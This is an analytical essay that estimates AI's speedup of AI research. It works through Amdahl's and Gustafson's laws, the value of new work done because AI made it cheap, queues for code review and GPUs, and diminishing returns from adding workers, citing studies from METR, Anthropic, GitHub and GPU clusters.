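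Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Most of Anthropic's code was already AI-written by the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person has more than tripled since, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models aren't much wordier than their predecessors. This is a good argument if people still read the code, but Kwa concedes that when coding is very fast, researchers may no longer have time to, and the code could then grow longer without anyone noticing.

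### How much depends on the assumptions?

Kwa's figure of 50% for β, coding's share of the job before AI, is roughly the median of what people called reasonable when asked. Researcher uplift depends far more on β than on σ. With M = 8 and σ = 1, researcher uplift is 8^β, which is 1.5 if coding was 20% of the job and 5.3 if it was 80%. Since 8 is 2 cubed, researcher uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of the time. With the correction for wordiness, and all code counted alike, the share has to exceed 47%. The few time-use surveys of developers and researchers don't settle whether it was above either threshold.

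The model also assumes that researchers divide their time optimally for research. Suppose σ is really 0.5 and coding is eight times as fast, but researchers keep coding for half their time because it has become more fun, or because managers can see merged code more easily than good judgment. They would produce eight times as much code, as observed. But they would do no more of the other work, which they now need most, and their researcher uplift would be only 1.78. Kwa's method would estimate it at 2.75 or more. At σ = 0, the same behavior would produce eight times as much code and no gain in research.

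Kwa trusts that researchers use their time well and concludes that code must be a fairly good replacement for other work. Someone confident that code is a poor replacement could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much of it. Data on how people at Anthropic spend their time would give a better estimate of the coding speedup, but it still wouldn't show whether they divide their time well. People can misjudge what helps them. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%, although Kwa puts part of that down to inexperience with the tools.

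Cunningham also warns that σ may not stay constant when speedups are large. If gold became 10% cheaper, hardly anyone would buy it in place of steel, but if it became 99% cheaper, people might make many things from it. Similarly, a large speedup in coding could lead people to use code in ways that nobody would have guessed from the effects of a small speedup. People could also run out of good uses for more code, in which case σ would start high and then fall.

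Lines of code are a weak measure even after correcting for wordiness, because some of the new code is useful but not very important. In October 2025, a post on Redwood Research's blog suggested that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. A reader objected that the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a lot, when developers at good companies are still responsible for what they merge, but well-written code can still add little to research.

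It's also unclear whose code the eightfold figure covers. Anthropic writes of the "typical engineer", but Kwa reads the number as an average over everyone who merged code in the previous twelve months. A few people with very high output could raise that average a lot. Some contributors build products rather than do research, and if the increase is mostly in product code, it is weak evidence of faster AI progress.

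Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up only coding makes the estimate too low. AI also helps with reading papers, analyzing data and other work. If it makes all of that 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa has put too much weight on one number. Rush says that this early on, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush also points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only around 2.5 times as much real code. In the simplest version of the model, that gives a researcher uplift of 1.6.

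Rush's objection seems right to me. For the second quarter of 2026, a speedup of something like 1.5x to 3x is a fairer range than Kwa's figures imply. Nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty about how much of the job coding used to be, how much of the new code is worth having, and whether researchers divide their time well.

Experiments can avoid counting lines. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model released four months earlier, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could inflate the result by adding easy work or writing longer code. But the pilot covers only one task, and it compares two AI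 models rather than comparing work with and without AI. To get from its 1.8x to a gain in research as a whole, you would still need to know σ and how much of the job consists of such tasks.

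## What do researchers do with the time they save?

How much the extra work that people take on with faster tools is worth depends on why nobody was doing it already.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

In 1988, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US ran three engineering and physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, and they measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 over a single processor. Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200 for those percentages.

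Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained the gap by how people use computers. Scientists with a bigger machine don't run the old simulation in a thousandth of the time. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, but loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before. So Gustafson held the running time fixed and let the amount of work grow. This gives a different formula, which Gustafson credits to E. Barsis at Sandia:

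scaled speedup = (1 − p) + p × s

The symbols mean the same as in Amdahl's law, except that p in Gustafson's law is the task's share of time after the speedup rather than before it.

In the earlier case, where coding was half the job and becomes ten times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.82. If the researcher still codes for four hours of an eight-hour day, p is 0.5 in both formulas, but Gustafson's formula gives 5.5 because the new day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI.

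Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical. They do give the same answer when applied to the same work. Without AI, coding would have taken 40 of those 44 hours, or 91%, and Amdahl's formula with p = 0.91 also gives 5.5. But the researcher never divided their time that way before AI, so you still have to choose whether to measure the speedup on the old day's work or the new day's.

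For the researcher above, the CES formula with σ = 1 puts the gain in value at 3.2x, between the two speedups. Gustafson's formula counts new work by the hours it would have taken without AI, which may not match its value. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) makes a similar distinction for computers, between doing more work and solving a larger problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, 100 times as much work solves a problem only ten times as large, and that problem may not be ten times as useful.

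The gap is widest for very large speedups. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. By Gustafson's formula, this 96x speedup on 1% of the day almost doubles output. If literature reviews also took 1% of the day before AI, the CES formula with σ = 1 gives a gain of about 5%. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work that would otherwise go undone, such as fact-checking and making charts, so the real gain is much less than a doubling.

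### The value of tasks that nobody did before

A more efficient car makes driving cheaper, so people drive more and use up some of the fuel they would have saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. Speeding up a research task can have the same effect. When plots take less time to make, researchers make more of them, and the additional plots are the ones that weren't worth the time before.

When researchers use AI to make plots they would never have made by hand, the time a plot takes with and without AI puts limits on what it is worth. Suppose a plot would have taken ten hours by hand and takes one hour with AI. It must be worth less than ten hours of the researcher's other work, or they would have made it by hand. It must also be worth at least one hour, or they wouldn't make it now. After subtracting the hour it takes, the gain is between zero and nine hours. In general, a new task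 that would have taken T hours and now goes s times as fast is worth between T/s and T hours.

Suppose the researcher makes two such plots a day and spends the other six hours on the same kind of work as before, at the same speed. Without AI, all this would have taken 26 hours, an apparent speedup of 3.25x. The table shows the actual gain, assuming that every hour of the old work is worth the same.

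| What each plot is worth, in hours of other work | Value of the day's work, in hours | Gain over a day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.00x |
| 1.2 | 8.4 | 1.05x |
| 2 | 10 | 1.25x |
| 5 | 16 | 2.00x |
| 10 | 26 | 3.25x |

So a tenfold speedup on a quarter of the working day might add only 5%.

Cunningham and Whitfill call a task like this a "Cadillac task" if it adds little value and people do it only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham compares the effect of AI to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper, as people might have expected. Someone who then switches from a Toyota to a Cadillac has a nicer car, but gains less than the difference between the old prices.

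You can sometimes narrow the range by looking at when people started doing the task. One of the two economists began building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had already reduced the time this took, but not enough to make it worthwhile. The apps must therefore be worth less than the time they would have taken with those tools, which is a much lower ceiling than the months they would have taken by hand. Similarly, if our researcher could already make the plot in three hours last year and didn't bother, it's worth between one and three hours.

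Kwa uses the same reasoning to estimate a minimum value for "barely useful code". Most people at METR get less than a 25x speedup on such code, so an hour's worth of it, measured by how long it would take by hand, must be worth at least 4% as much as an hour's worth of the core code they would otherwise write by hand. Kwa also describes a scenario that could make researcher uplift lower than the models' estimates, in which AI speeds up this kind of code more than 20x but the code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. At exactly 20x, an hour spent on it would produce one to four hours' worth of normal code, a gain of zero to three hours over writing normal code by hand.

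### How much of the work is new?

The most detailed figures come from August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Survey respondents estimated that, on average, 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. The *Claude at Work Survey* counted only work where "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". Respondents answered by choosing a range, such as 20–40%, so the average is approximate.

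The staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so the new work was roughly 16% of everything they did. Suppose it also took 16% of their time, and that AI made these tasks three times as fast. Gustafson's formula would then give a 32% increase in output from the new work, but the actual increase could be anywhere from zero to 32%. The staff estimated their total productivity gain at 50%, and whether that estimate is believable depends heavily on how valuable the new work was.

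The answers weren't anonymous, and people who were enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Respondents were also using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are now far behind the best models. The share of new work may well have risen since, because more tasks now take little effort.

METR has a smaller but more concrete sample from early 2026. One staff member reviewed eight of their own code changes and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the hours that all eight would have taken by hand. If AI made all eight five times as fast, the gain in value would be between 3.1x and 5x. This suggests that new work can make up a large part of a measured time saving, though the sample covers only one person and a share of by-hand hours isn't comparable with Anthropic's 27%.

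New work also made it harder for METR to run its later trial, in which developers had to do a random half of their tasks without AI. METR found that 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR concludes that the trial missed tasks with a high expected uplift and so probably underestimated the productivity gain. That seems right for tasks the developers would have done even without AI. But some of the missing tasks may be ones that nobody would do without it, and saving a lot of time on those could add very little value.

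Time-use data may not show the rebound at all. Someone who spends an hour a week on translation both before and after AI may once have translated only important documents, and now also translate paragraphs they're mildly curious about. METR makes this objection to an estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The estimate uses time savings from individual chats to represent whole categories of work. If people switch to different tasks within a category, even a huge speedup on the tasks they now do may produce only a tiny gain in value. Anthropic's staff reported spending slightly less time on most categories of work while producing a lot more in each, which could hide the same kind of switch.

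Kwa gives three examples of barely useful code that people at METR generate with AI and wouldn't write by hand. One is a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Another is a web page for following AI agents during long runs. In the third, someone redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Anthropic's staff mentioned interactive data dashboards, documentation, testing and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth the effort by hand.

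People may also mistake much more output for much more value. In its survey of technical workers, METR looked closely at seven people who, on two or more questions, had claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. METR could see public results in only two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. In another case, AI agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the person had gained more in speed or quantity than in value.

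### Better research, or just more of it?

Some of the new work surely makes research better. Anthropic's pretraining team used Claude Code largely to build new features, much of it for running extra experiments. Other staff tested their code more thoroughly, or kept working on problems they would once have given up on. One researcher had many copies of Claude try different approaches to the same problem. Small fixes can also save time later. About 8.6% of Claude Code tasks at Anthropic fixed minor annoyances, such as badly organized code, that people would normally have left alone.

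It could make sense to use AI even to redo the statistics as a sanity check. Suppose the check takes ten hours by hand or one hour with AI, and one time in twenty it catches a mistake that would have wasted 40 hours. Each check then prevents an average of two hours of wasted work, so it's worth doing with AI but not by hand. The research becomes more reliable, and the researcher gains an average of one hour per check. Counting only the time saved on the check itself would put the gain at nine hours.

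New work can be worth more than the time it would have taken without AI, if people used to misjudge it. A researcher might have skipped tests that were worth writing even by hand, because they found testing boring or because a colleague would have to deal with the bugs. METR accepts that such mistakes and poor incentives can push the gain in value outside its usual limits. AI also lets people do work they don't have the skills for. A back-end engineer at Anthropic, who normally works on the parts of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude and doubted they could have done it alone. Such work would have taken them a very long time without AI, so the limits don't narrow down its value much, unless a colleague could have done it quickly.

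But new work can also be worth less to the lab than the time it takes, because it can use other people's time as well as that of the person who starts it. Suppose a code change is worth two hours of work and takes its author one hour with AI, so the author has a good reason to make it. If a colleague then has to spend an hour and a half reviewing it, the lab has lost half an hour, even before counting any delay to other changes waiting for review. Similarly, when all the chips are in use, an extra experiment delays or replaces another, so the lab gains only if the new one is more informative.

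More work also needs more attention from the person directing it. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) proposes a model in which someone has to specify what the AI should do, check the results and correct mistakes. Better AI reduces the effort this takes per unit of work, but the total effort remains proportional to the size of the job. Liang expects people to use AI to get through more routine problems in the same time (Gustafson's pattern), without speeding up the novel parts of research. Proportional effort is an assumption of the model, though, and Liang concedes that it might not hold for agents that can learn during a task. The pretraining team's extra experiments may also be an exception, if some of them test ideas that nobody would otherwise have tried.

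Researchers choose most of this work themselves, so on average it's probably worth at least the time they spend on it. That is only weak evidence of a large gain, because they would make the same choice if the work were only slightly better than the alternative. Extra experiments and checks are more likely to speed up research than dashboards are, but they are also the most likely to need scarce chips.

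To find out how much people value the new tasks, Cunningham suggests deliberately making each one slightly more tedious, such as by adding five minutes of CAPTCHAs, and seeing which ones people stop doing. If someone stops making a plot because it takes 65 minutes instead of 60, the plot can't have been worth much more to them than an hour of their time.

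## Where does work pile up when coding gets faster?

Every extra code change needs a review, and every extra experiment needs chips. If AI speeds up coding but not code review or experiments, work piles up at those later steps, and waiting times can grow much faster than the amount of work.

### Why waits grow so fast

The basic rule of queues is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

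items in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

If nine changes a day enter code review and each spends a day there, nine changes are in review on average. This relationship, called Little's law, holds for almost any queue that isn't growing without end. It can also be used to calculate the average wait from the number of open changes and the rate at which they are merged. A team that merges 12 changes a day and usually has 60 open takes five days, on average, to get a change through.

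Predicting the wait takes a few more assumptions. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and handles them one at a time. Changes arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time in review, including the wait, is then

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of changes the team can review per day and λ is the number that arrive.

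| Changes arriving per day | Share of review capacity in use | Average time in review | Average number in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

Waits grow because reviewers can't use a quiet morning to review changes that arrive in the afternoon. If reviewers are busy 50% of the time, they soon catch up after a surge. At 95%, they can clear only half a change a day beyond what arrives, so a backlog of ten takes about 20 days to clear. If 10 or more changes arrive each day, reviewers have no spare capacity and the backlog grows without limit.

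Longer review times can cancel all the time that faster coding saves on a given change. Suppose a change used to take two days to write and 0.2 days to get through review. AI cuts the writing to 0.2 days, and the team now submits 9.5 changes a day instead of 5, which raises the review time to two days. The team merges 1.9 times as many changes, but each one still takes 2.2 days from start to finish.

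Waits also depend on how much the jobs vary in size. For a single queue with random arrivals, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

W = (1/μ) × [1 + ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2]

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use (λ/μ), and C is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. The table above has C = 1. With nine changes a day, the average time in review is 0.55 days if all reviews take equally long, and 2.35 days if C is 2. So a few huge changes can delay many small ones.

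Both formulas assume that jobs arrive independently, which is a poor description of how AI agents submit them. If an agent submits twelve one-hour jobs at once to an idle machine, they wait 5.5 hours on average, even if no other jobs arrive that day. On Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, such bursts accounted for most of the long waits, according to *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026).

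### The theory of constraints

A process with several steps can't produce more than its slowest step allows. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management writer, built a method on this fact, called the theory of constraints, in his 1984 novel *The Goal* and later books. A manager using the method first finds the limiting step, then gets as much as possible out of its existing capacity and paces all the other steps to match it. The manager spends money on expanding the step only after that, and then checks again for the limiting step, because it may now be a different one.

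Suppose a lab can code 6 experiments a week, review the code for 10 and run 8 on its chips. It completes 6, because coding is the limit. If AI lets it code 24 a week, it completes 8, or 1.33 times as many, because chips are now the limit. If everyone keeps coding at full speed, 14 experiments a week pile up waiting for review and another 2 waiting for chips.

This lab would make more progress if it stopped wasting runs on buggy code, coded only about 8 experiments a week, and spent the time saved on choosing them well. Hiring reviewers wouldn't help yet, because review isn't the limit. But if the lab then buys enough chips for 12 experiments a week, it will complete only 10, because review will have become the limit.

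The second and third steps make it harder to keep waits short. To keep the chips always busy, the lab needs some experiments waiting for them. The other steps need spare capacity, or the chips will sometimes have nothing to run.

### The queue for chips

Frontier labs don't seem to publish how long their experiments wait for chips, but other organizations do. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) studied a university cluster of 319 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, over ten days in fall 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several. But the jobs used only 29% of the cluster's GPU computing capacity. Each job reserved whole GPUs, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of what they reserved. People also estimated poorly how long their jobs would run, which made scheduling harder.

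*GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix of waiting and spare capacity in an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. The median wait for tasks that needed eight GPUs was 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as for single-GPU tasks, while 26% to 37% of the high-end GPUs had no task assigned. Run times varied widely, with one in ten language-model tasks running for more than 6.4 hours and one in a hundred for more than 19.8 days.

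Large jobs may have to wait even when chips are idle, because they need all their chips at once, preferably close together. One free GPU on each of eight machines may be no use to them. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) found that this kind of fragmentation caused 98% of the delays for jobs that needed more than eight GPUs in a Microsoft cluster in 2017.

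The closest published match to a frontier lab is probably Shanghai AI Laboratory, which used 4,704 GPUs in two clusters to develop language models in 2023. According to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the smallest jobs waited longest because the lab reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, and low-priority tests of its models had to share the rest. In the newer cluster, these tests made up 93% of jobs but used only 0.8% of the GPU time.

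These clusters had much less slack than the university's, with median GPU utilization of 97% and 99%. But in one coding test, the GPU did useful work for only about half of the job. The rest of the time was spent loading the model, preparing data and checking answers. Separating these steps from the GPU work let the lab finish a set of tests up to 1.8 times as fast.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's two research clusters ran at 83% and 85% of capacity. It calls this "fully loaded" and says that any downtime leads to excessive queueing. In the simple model above, at 85% use, the average job would take 6.7 times as long as the run itself, counting time in the queue. Waits are shorter on real clusters because they run many jobs side by side, and a new job can take whichever chips become free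 first.

Average wait times can also hide how unevenly the waiting is spread. In one cluster at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, three people, the top 1% of users, bore over 70% of the queueing time, according to *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021). If those three are working on the experiment that everyone else needs, the typical wait is a poor measure of the lab's pace.

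Faster coding could lengthen or shorten these queues. It makes it easier to submit more experiments, often in bursts, but also to test a program before it takes up scarce chips. In the Microsoft cluster, about 30% of jobs either failed or were killed early, and programming errors were the main cause of failure. Jeon and colleagues suggested trying each job on a small pool of machines first, which would save chip time but can't make up for an overall shortage of chips.

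### Deciding what enters a large training run

Large training runs add a different kind of wait, because they start on particular dates. Suppose a lab starts one every four months. An improvement that is ready at a random time waits an average of two months for the next start. If faster coding gets it ready two weeks sooner, it will usually still join the same run and gain nothing. About one time in nine, it will catch an earlier run and gain four months. The average gain is still two weeks, but someone watching only a few projects would probably see no gain.

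Someone also has to choose among the candidates. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes the people who make the final decisions on architecture and data as a bottleneck that "seems impossible" to scale, but says the teams that acquire data and build evaluations are very easy to grow. This is one writer's judgment, but it is plausible because two improvements that each work alone may not work together. Someone still has to consider all the decisions together, even if they are split among more people.

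More candidates can still help if the decision makers can tell which are best. Suppose a run has room for ten changes, and the benefits of the candidates follow a bell curve. The best ten of 20 candidates average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best ten of 40 average about 1.2. So doubling the number of candidates improves the model even with only ten changes. But the same few people have to compare 40 candidates, and testing each one takes time on chips.

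Slow decisions can also waste computing power. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) used real job records to simulate a cluster four hours before a large pretraining job was due to start. Reserving over 1,200 machines for the job cut the share of machines in use from 90% to below 50%. If a lab postponed such a run to settle a last question, the reserved machines would stay idle longer.

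### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens when AI makes coding faster is about code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave staff a year to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

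It reached the target in the tenth month. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number merged per engineer rose slightly more, by a factor of 2.3. The increase came as each developer started using AI and then used it more, and hardly any of it came at the time of the announcement.

The developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so AI may not account for all of the doubling. He et al. compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate of the effect is 1.46x. Some of their other methods give lower estimates. The true effect could also be larger, because the main comparison removes any gain that all developers shared.

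The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Human review did not keep up with coding. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

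These figures suggest that people hardly got faster at careful review. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the share that got comments fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with comments rose about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The rest of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or went through with no human review.

The waiting times fit this explanation. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of pull requests went from first commit to merge. For pull requests that received a comment from a human, that time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell as more of them skipped human review.

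The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly despite less human review. After an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These coarse measures would miss many defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, but the results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

### From lines of code to finished software

A merged change still needs more work before it becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at each stage along the way for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect.

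The table shows the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a version that developers publish for others to use.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Fitted model for autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 52% |
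| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | no estimate |

The headline result combines the three kinds of tools: commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. This slightly exaggerates the gap because autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so the study counts their commits but assigns them no effect on releases. Without these agents, the figures are about 145% and 30%.

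To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues use a chain of CES functions, the same kind of formula that describes how researchers combine coding with other work. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. If the stage before produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output rises by a factor of

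G = [θ A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage by which output rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For autocomplete, A is 3.28 at the first step, so G is 1.54. That 1.54 then becomes the A of the next step, and so on down the table.

A σ of 0.25 means code and human effort are strong complements. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, barely more than autocomplete does. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must also have helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the pull requests, which rose much more than the model predicts from faster code writing alone.

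A blog post also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* applies Amdahl's law to the results. It finds that about 35% of the work sped up with each generation of tools, which would cap the gain in releases at 1.53x. But that cap holds only if AI doesn't speed up the other 65%, and the agents' results suggest that it does.

Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. Developers who publish on a fixed schedule can put twice as much into each release without publishing more often. But app store data give some evidence against a large gain that release counts miss. Before coding agents, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month. That rose to about 100,000 in April 2026, but new apps as a group attracted no more use in their first three months than before.

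### Why the two studies agree

At He and colleagues' company, merged changes doubled with no rise in reversals, while Demirer and colleagues found that most of the gain disappears before release. These results are compatible because they cover different stages. Pull requests are the only measure the two studies share, and there Demirer and colleagues' effects add up to an increase of about 150%, or 2.5x, close to the 2.1x at He and colleagues' company. Both figures are well above the 1.3x that Demirer and colleagues found for releases. He and colleagues had no release records, so the gain at their company may also have shrunk later.

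A low reversal rate doesn't show that the extra changes were valuable. Developers reverse a change when it breaks something, but they have little reason to reverse a working feature that nobody uses.

The company also changed how it reviewed code. Demirer and colleagues' fitted model assumes that human effort at each later stage stays fixed and that every change needs it. The company merged so many more changes partly because it stopped requiring that effort for many of them.

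### Why σ is lower here than at Anthropic

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output seemed to imply a σ of at least 0.5, twice the value in the GitHub study, but the two values describe different inputs. At Anthropic, σ measures how well code can replace the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking about which idea is best. In the GitHub study, it measures how well more code can replace the effort of turning that code into a product, which includes reviewing it, and writing more changes doesn't help anyone review the earlier ones.

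The same lab could therefore have both values.

Both values are rough. The 0.25 comes from fitting two numbers to five average effects of a 2022 autocomplete tool, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The value for Anthropic is too high if its staff write more code than is good for their research.

### What carries over to research

People seem to be reviewing less of the code in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, although that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about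 50% to below 30%. At Anthropic, engineers now direct Claude and review its code instead of typing code themselves, so review takes up more of the job.

In some ways, research should lose less of the gain from faster coding than commercial software does. Researchers write much of their code to answer a question, and the answer is useful even if nobody releases the program. A better training method also doesn't need app store customers. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases but only 12% in older ones, which favors research projects that start from fresh code.

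A software company can skip careful review because bad changes are usually easy to reverse. A lab can do the same for small experiments, but a mistake discovered two months into a large training run is hard to reverse, so the lab has less room to skip checks there. Software companies also rarely need thousands of chips to find out whether a change works.

A lab could look for its limiting step by counting the items waiting for review, for chips and for a decision. If one count keeps rising while the others stay level, that step is probably the limit. But the count can mislead if people start skipping the step. At He and colleagues' company, the overall delay fell in 2026 while careful review stayed slow, so a lab would also need to track how much of its work still gets careful review.

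## Do more workers, human or AI, make research faster?

A lab that is short of people to write or review code can hire more of them or start more AI agents. Either way, someone has to instruct the new workers and combine their work with everyone else's.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks gave three reasons. New people have to learn the project, and the people already working on it have to stop to teach them. Some tasks can't be divided, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. And the more people there are, the more time they spend keeping each other informed.

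Suppose a manager adds three people to a team of five. For four weeks the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. After that, all eight work at full speed. If the original team needed ten more weeks, the project now takes 8.5, but if it needed five, the project now takes 5.4. Brooks's law says that adding people to a late project makes it later. In this example, that is true only if the original team needed less than six more weeks.

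The effort spent on communication can grow faster than the team. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, so tripling the team creates almost ten times as many pairs. Most organizations avoid this by splitting people into groups. Thirty people in five groups of six, where only the group leaders talk across groups, form 85 pairs, but news then passes between two groups only through their two leaders.

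Studies of open-source software disagree about how team size affects productivity. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output can grow faster than the team, whereas an earlier study of 58 projects had found the opposite. One side had sampled large, popular projects and the other a random selection. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues assembled a larger set of projects to explain such disagreements. According to a replication study, *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), they found that output per person fell as teams grew, whichever measure of productivity they used. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes another analysis, of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which the benefit of a larger team began to fade above ten members.

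Falling output per person is a weaker claim than Brooks's law, though. If a team doubles and each member produces 30% less, the team still produces 40% more. So these studies are better evidence of diminishing returns than of extra people slowing a project down.

### One number for all of this

Forecasters usually express the diminishing returns from adding workers with an exponent, λ. In their models, multiplying the amount of parallel labor by N has the same effect as making the original workers N^λ times as fast.

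| λ | Twice the labor | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15x | 1.6x | 2.5x |
| 0.4 | 1.3x | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 10x |
| 0.7 | 1.6x | 5.0x | 25x |

At λ = 0.5, a hundred copies of a team are worth one team working ten times as fast.

The forecasting model from AI Futures sets λ to about 0.5 by default, and other forecasters have argued for values from 0.2 to 0.55. AI Futures says that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The choice of λ can shift a forecast by years. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* discusses a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by two years under aggressive assumptions and five under best-guess ones.

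Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. A low λ sometimes includes the effect of scarce computing power, so a model that limits compute separately would count that effect twice.

A single λ also probably doesn't hold at every scale. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers would be worth 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But they would also be worth one researcher working 16 times as fast, and it's hard to believe that one such researcher could match a whole frontier lab.

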